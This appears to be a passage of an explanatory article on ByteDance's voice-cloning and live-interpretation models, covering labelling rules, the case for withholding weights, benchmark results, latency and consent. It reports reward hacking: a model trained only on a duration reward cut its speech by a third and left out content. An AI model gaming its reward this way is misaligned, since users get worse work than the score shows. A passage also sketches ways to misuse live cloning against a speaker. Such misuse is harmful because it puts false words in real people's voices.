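Separate labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Synthetic audio must have a noticeable label, such as a spoken notice or distinctive sound in the recording, or a clear notice in the app. The file's metadata must also include a label identifying the provider. A service may leave out the noticeable label at a user's request if its agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps records for at least six months.

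Audiobook publishers could use that exception, and so could fraudsters, though a fraudster who did would leave a record. The metadata is easier to evade because it is lost when someone re-records the sound. The rules apply to ByteDance's services in China, but they have little practical effect on someone running a downloaded model in another country.

### The case for keeping the weights

ByteDance can apply its checks only while it runs the model itself. As the host, it can refuse a clip, record who generated what, and close an account after a complaint. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes watermarking and active monitoring meant to let OpenAI trace how people use its own cloning model. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove the checks, and the company can't recall the copies.

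*T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that its model could help people impersonate others and commit fraud. The developers still published it for research instead of withholding it, and urged anyone building a product on it to consider watermarks and consent checks. Careful companies may follow that advice, but fraudsters have no reason to.

ByteDance released part of MegaTTS 3, a voice-cloning model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It withheld the weights of the encoder, which turns a recording into the numerical form that the rest of the model uses to imitate a voice. On the model's download page, ByteDance says it did this "for security issues". Users can use voices that ByteDance has already encoded, and researchers can submit clips of up to 24 seconds, which ByteDance promises to encode and publish after checking them for safety.

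Similarly, the French lab Kyutai (2025) published its speech model and hundreds of voices but withheld the means of cloning new ones "to prevent abuse".

However, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a user-made page, reports that an unofficial encoder has made cloning possible, so withholding the original encoder only delayed it. Outsiders would have much more to rebuild for Seed-TTS, because ByteDance withheld the whole system.

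### The case against

In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc argued that outsiders could help find and fix vulnerabilities if they had the whole model, and that a missing part limits their ability to study it. The argument about vulnerabilities fits ordinary software better, because developers can patch a security hole but can't remove a cloning model's ability to imitate voices without defeating its purpose.

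The point about research is stronger. People who build detectors or study whether listeners can recognise cloned speech need many examples of it. They can buy speech from ByteDance, but they can't inspect the model or be sure that it will stay the same during a study. If the enrolment check works, it also stops them from cloning the voices in public datasets, because those speakers aren't there to read the sentence.

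Critics can also argue that withholding one model achieves little when other developers publish similar ones. ByteDance's public test set allows the models to be compared. The table gives Mandarin results from Wizwand's *Zero-shot Speech Generation on Seed-TTS Eval zh (test)*, a collection of published scores from May 2026. The error rate counts characters instead of words, and the similarity scores are multiplied by 100.

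| Model | Weights | Error rate (%) | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS (2024) | Withheld | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| VoxCPM-0.5B | Public | 0.93 | 77.2 |
| CosyVoice-3-0.5B | Public | 1.16 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS-25Hz-0.6B | Public | 1.18 | not listed |
| F5-TTS | Public | 1.56 | 74.1 |

VoxCPM makes fewer errors than Seed-TTS, and CosyVoice 3 and Qwen3-TTS make almost the same number as Seed-TTS. Seed-TTS has the highest similarity score in the table, but VoxCPM and CosyVoice 3 also score above real recordings. Gaps this small mean little, but the scores suggest that by 2026 anyone could download a model roughly as good as the 2024 Seed-TTS at short, ordinary Mandarin sentences.

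VoxCPM and Qwen3-TTS use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, while the F5-TTS weights are licensed for non-commercial use only. These terms matter to companies choosing a model, but they don't prevent criminals from using one.

These models are also easy to use. The software developer Simon Willison tried Qwen3-TTS on a web page with a "Clone & Generate" button. He recorded himself reading a page from his website and gave the model a new text to speak.

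The argument that similar models already exist was much weaker in June 2024, when Seed-TTS was far ahead of earlier systems in ByteDance's listening tests. Publishing the weights then would have given everyone a much better cloning tool than those systems. Publishing the 2024 version's weights now would add little.

The table doesn't cover Seed TTS 3.0. If it clones well from a few noisy seconds of phone audio, its weights could still give fraudsters an ability that the public models don't. But ByteDance already sells that ability for half a cent a minute, so the benefit of withholding the weights depends on how well it screens its customers. Outsiders could test this screening without the weights by trying to enrol voices with the speakers' permission but without their help, and counting how many the service accepts.

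## Seed LiveInterpret 2.0: live interpretation in the speaker's own voice

Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, which ByteDance released in July 2025, translates between Chinese and English while a person is still talking, and speaks the translation in that person's voice. Seed-TTS works from a reference clip and a finished text, but a live interpreter receives the words a few at a time and has to learn the voice from the speech it is translating.

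### Why live translation lags

An interpreter who waits longer makes fewer mistakes but falls further behind. In Chinese, for example, "the proposal that the board rejected last week" ends with the word for "proposal". An interpreter has to wait for that word or guess it before starting the English phrase. Professionals usually run three to six seconds behind the speaker, a range that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite in *Towards Achieving Human Parity on End-to-end Simultaneous Speech Translation via LLM Agent*.

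Traditional automatic interpretation systems chain three programs together: a speech recogniser, a translator and a speech synthesiser. Each needs output from the one before it, so delays add up and mistakes carry forward. In an example from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, a commercial system transcribed "not have rights" as "nut have rights", then translated it into Chinese that means "lunatics all have rights".

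Many commercial systems hide some of the delay by showing a quick guess on screen and rewriting it as more words arrive. This works for subtitles, but a system that speaks can't revise what the listener has already heard.

### CLASI, the text-only predecessor

ByteDance's first version, from 2024, was CLASI (Cross Language Agent - Simultaneous Interpretation), also known as Seed LiveInterpret 1.0. It produced only text. A single language model took in encoded audio and wrote the translation, without a separate transcription step.

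CLASI learned from human interpreters when to translate. The interpreters marked where they would cut real speech into chunks that make sense on their own. On each pass, the model translates any complete chunks and outputs the time the last one ended, and the next pass starts from there. If no chunk is complete, it outputs nothing. It also keeps its earlier translations as context and can look up specialist terms in a database.

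The CLASI team created the test set and the score that ByteDance later used for version 2.0. The test set, RealSI, has ten video clips in each direction, averaging about five minutes, from fields such as law, finance and sport. Most of the speakers talk casually, without a script. Raters divide the translation into fragments, usually one sentence each, and decide whether each fragment conveys the speaker's core meaning accurately and clearly. The score, called the valid information proportion (VIP), is the share that pass:

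VIP = valid fragments / all fragments

One wrong keyword is enough to fail a fragment. For example, an otherwise correct sentence failed because it had "restless" instead of the software term "RESTful".

CLASI scored 78.0% from Chinese to English and 74.9% from English to Chinese. The higher figures in the paper's abstract, 81.3% and 78.0%, come from four clips in each direction. The best commercial systems scored 35.4% and 41.6% on those clips. CLASI's first words appeared after 4.2 seconds in English and 6.0 seconds in Chinese.

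The "human parity" in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. It refers to a level of 80%, which the researchers took as that of a good interpreter based on earlier literature. Ding (2026) points out in *Machine interpreting competitiveness* that no human interpreters worked on the same speeches as the system.

### Listening and speaking at once

*Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (Cheng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates speech into speech with one model. The team started with a pre-trained language model and attached an audio encoder so that it could take in sound as it arrives. The model outputs speech tokens and, optionally, the translation as text.

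The design is duplex, meaning that input and output run at the same time. The system cuts the incoming audio into chunks, and after each one the model generates an output based on that chunk and everything before it:

p(y₁, …, y_T | audio) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | audioₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here *yₜ* is the output after chunk *t*, and each earlier *x* is a pair of an audio chunk and the model's output for it. An empty output means that the model waits for more audio, so there is no separate rule for when to speak. In the sentence about the board, the model could output nothing for several chunks and start speaking once "proposal" arrives.

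The team first continued training the model on nearly 100 billion tokens of mixed tasks, including transcription, speech synthesis and text. ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data and warns that flaws in it can cause inconsistent accents and mispronunciations. The team then fine-tuned the model on human-annotated examples to teach it when to speak, how to tell speakers apart and how to clone their voices.

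It is unclear how much of Seed-TTS this system uses. Cheng, Bao and colleagues cite the Seed-TTS paper for their pre-training method and audio tokens, but they don't describe reusing its tokenizer, diffusion model or vocoder. They also don't explain how the system turns the tokens into sound. The two systems may share parts, since both come from ByteDance.

### Training for speed without losing the meaning

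After fine-tuning, the model translated well but was slower than professional interpreters. ByteDance used reinforcement learning to speed it up, with some rewards for each step and others for the whole session.

The step rewards compare the model's output with a reference translation, chunk by chunk. When the reference is silent, the model gets a reward for staying silent. Otherwise, it gets rewards for speaking, translating accurately, taking no longer than the reference and using the correct output format.

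The session rewards cover the quality of the complete translation and the average wait before each piece of it. The reward for waiting is

r = −max(l, average wait)

where *l* is the longest acceptable wait. Once the average wait is below *l*, going faster earns nothing extra, which limits the temptation to trade accuracy for speed.

Reward hacking was a problem here, as it was for Seed-TTS. When the researchers trained the model only on the reward for duration, it shortened its speech by about a third and left out much of the content. It could score well this way because the duration reward penalises speech only for running too long. BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 56 to 48 for Chinese to English and from 58 to 46 for English to Chinese. When the researchers added the reward for accuracy, the speech was still about 15% shorter than before reinforcement learning,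 but BLEURT hardly changed.

The order of training also mattered. The team compared three schemes on in-house recordings. Lag here is the average delay in seconds.

| Rewards | Chinese to English: VIP (%) | Lag | English to Chinese: VIP (%) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step only | 70 | 2.62 | 76 | 3.16 |
| Session only | 67 | 2.20 | 72 | 2.69 |
| Step first, then both | 71 | 2.30 | 76 | 2.78 |

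Training on the session rewards alone produced the fastest model but also the least accurate. The two-stage scheme produced a model that was nearly as fast and lost no accuracy.

ByteDance Seed reports that reinforcement learning cut latency by more than 20%, but the reduction varies by measure. In Chinese-to-English interpretation on RealSI, the time to the first words fell by 36%, from 4.26 to 2.71 seconds, while the average lag fell by 11%, from 5.80 to 5.18 seconds.

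### Cloning a voice from the conversation

Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 clones a speaker's voice from the speech it is translating, so it needs no prior recording. In a conversation, it clones each speaker's voice separately. ByteDance demonstrated this with the voices of fictional characters, including Pigsy from *Journey to the West*.

The technical report doesn't explain the cloning step by step, but the duplex design suggests how it works. The model's input includes everything the speaker has said so far, so the live speech can serve as the reference clip. If the model begins translating after two and a half seconds, it starts with at most that much of the voice to copy.

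ByteDance published no measurement of how similar the cloned voice is to the speaker's. Its report's comparison of systems marks voice cloning with a tick or a cross, and the human score for speech output doesn't include voice similarity.

In an outside test, Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2025, *UniSS*) asked six bilingual listeners to compare translated speech with the original, on a scale where 4 means "probably the same" speaker and 5 "definitely the same". Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 averaged 4.19, behind the researchers' own system, UniSS (4.42), and two chained systems that used the open voice-cloning model CosyVoice 2 (4.33 and 4.35). But it had the highest scores for naturalness (4.69) and for preserving emotion (4.56).

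With six listeners, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in similarity scores could easily be due to chance. The comparison also probably put ByteDance's system at a disadvantage, because the others could use the whole recording before they started to speak. We can reasonably conclude that the clone usually sounds like the speaker, and that ByteDance has no clear lead over open models in voice similarity.

### ByteDance's results on RealSI

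For text output, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 averaged a VIP of 74.8 across the two directions. The next-highest system, an unnamed commercial one, averaged 47.3.

For speech, raters also scored each fragment's delay, pace, pronunciation and fluency from 1 to 5. A fragment fails if it gets a 1 on any of these, however good the translation. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 averaged 66.3 on this stricter score. The same commercial system scored 3.0 from Chinese and 5.6 from English, probably in large part because of its delay. It lagged by an average of 48 seconds in one direction and 34 in the other, and any delay of ten seconds or more gets a 1.

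Despite these large leads, there is only weak evidence that version 2.0 translates more accurately than CLASI. CLASI averaged 76.5 over all ten clips, slightly above the new system's 74.8. The raters in 2025 may also have been more lenient or heard different clips, since the open model SeamlessStreaming scored 22.0 from Chinese in that evaluation and only 13.2 in the earlier one. Version 2.0 is clearly faster, and it produces speech, which CLASI did not.

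ByteDance Seed describes the results as close to the level of professional interpreters, but again did not have interpreters translate the same clips. Ding made that comparison in February 2026, testing 26 interpreters and five commercial systems on English-to-Chinese interpretation. One of the systems was ByteDance's Doubao, but Ding anonymised the results. The study assessed only the text of the translations, so it does not measure the quality of the cloned speech.

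On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the best system conveyed meaning about as well as the better human interpreters. On an unscripted interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no system came near the stronger interpreters. Doubao therefore fell short on the interview, whichever label it had, and the interview resembles the casual speech in RealSI more than Sunak's speech does.

### Two ways to measure delay

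ByteDance advertises a delay of about 2.5 seconds for speech, which is the average time until the first piece of translation (2.71 seconds into English and 2.34 into Chinese). This figure doesn't measure how well the system keeps up after that.

Average lag measures how far the translation runs behind the speaker over the whole clip. The same table in *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* gives an average lag of 5.18 seconds into English and 4.75 seconds into Chinese. A listener would therefore usually be about five seconds behind, which is within the normal range for a human interpreter but twice the advertised figure.

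Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tested the commercial version in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*. They ran five English conference talks of about ten minutes each through Volcano Engine's interface. By then, the service also offered German and Japanese.

They used a speech recogniser to transcribe the translated speech and time every word, then matched each sentence to its source. For each word, they measured latency as the difference between when it came and when it would have come if the translation had kept pace with the speaker perfectly. They measured quality with xCOMET-XL, an automatic score. The last column of the table shows how often the recogniser's transcript differed from the text the system supplied, so a high figure suggests unclear speech.

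| Into | Average latency (s) | Quality | Transcript errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.3 | 72.8 | 4.5 |
| German | 7.9 | 85.4 | 15.4 |
| Japanese | 9.4 | 45.5 | 27.6 |

Translation quality was higher than SeamlessStreaming's in all three languages, though SeamlessStreaming was much faster. Into Japanese, for example, it averaged 2.4 seconds.

Average lag into Chinese was 5.3 seconds in this test, close to the 4.75 seconds in ByteDance's own. The longer talks, the different formula or the network connection could explain the difference. The 2.5-second figure is lower mostly because it measures the starting delay rather than the average lag.

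RealSI doesn't cover German or Japanese, so the delays in those languages have to be considered separately. Xue and colleagues attribute them to the length of the translated speech. Chinese translations were usually 0.5 to 2.5 seconds shorter per sentence than the English, so the system could catch up, but Japanese translations were up to three seconds longer. If each translated sentence ran two seconds longer than the original, the translation of a 100-sentence talk would end 200 seconds behind.

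Near the end of the talks, the Japanese speech was more than 200 seconds late, so the audience would have heard the conclusion during the next speaker's talk. The average delay was only 9.4 seconds, partly because the formula leaves out words spoken after the original talk has finished. The garbled Japanese also makes both figures less certain, since the method has to recognise the words before it can time them.

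When the system translated clips of about 45 seconds from four European languages into English, the delay varied less, from 5.5 to 5.9 seconds. The system seems usable for short exchanges and for interpreting long talks into Chinese, but not for interpreting long talks into Japanese. The German average falls between seven and nine seconds, a delay that scores 2 out of 5 on ByteDance's own rating scale.

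### Consent when there is no enrolment

ByteDance's enrolment check can't be used in live interpretation because it needs a recording that a customer submits for cloning. The system clones whoever is speaking, who may not be the customer. A traveller who uses it to talk to a shopkeeper has agreed to ByteDance's terms, but the shopkeeper hasn't and may not know that the service is copying their voice.

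The best defence of this design is that LiveInterpret can only translate what the speaker says, whereas a Seed-TTS user can type any sentence and hear it in the cloned voice. A fraudster could not use LiveInterpret to produce an English confession in a victim's voice unless the victim had confessed in Chinese. This makes live interpretation much less useful for fraud and is a good reason to accept a lighter check than for ordinary cloning.

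Consent is still needed because translations can be wrong. On RealSI, about 30% of the text fragments from English to Chinese failed. Many of those failures were presumably harmless, but Ding found that even the best machines were more prone to distort the meaning than human interpreters, who more often left things out selectively. A distortion attributes a false statement to the speaker rather than just leaving the listener knowing less. When a human interpreter makes that mistake, the different voice reminds listeners that the words are the interpreter's. With a clone, a recording of the meeting would seem to show the speaker making the false statement.

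The defence also depends on the speaker being present. Someone could play an old interview into the microphone and get audio of the interviewee speaking another language. They could edit the interview first, or run it several times and keep the most damaging mistranslation. They might also try playing a few seconds of the victim's voice and then speaking themselves, to see whether the model keeps using the victim's voice. The model is trained to tell speakers apart, which should make this last attack harder, but ByteDance has published no test of it.

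*Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* has no passage on consent, misuse or watermarks. Volcano Engine lists a voice-cloning agreement and special terms for generative models in its documentation, but a customer who accepts them can't consent for the other people in the conversation. A simple safeguard would be to use a neutral voice until each speaker agrees to have their voice cloned, since the conversation would still be translated.

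### Availability

ByteDance made the model available on Volcano Engine as Doubao Simultaneous Interpretation 2.0 on 24 July 2025, the day of the announcement. The company also planned to add the model to its Ola Friend earbuds at the end of August, which would make them the first device to support it.

There was no sign of a successor as of summer 2026. Volcengine still listed version 2.0 as its interpretation service in June, and in August the ByteDance Seed speech team's page listed Seed LiveInterpret among the team's latest work and mentioned no newer version.
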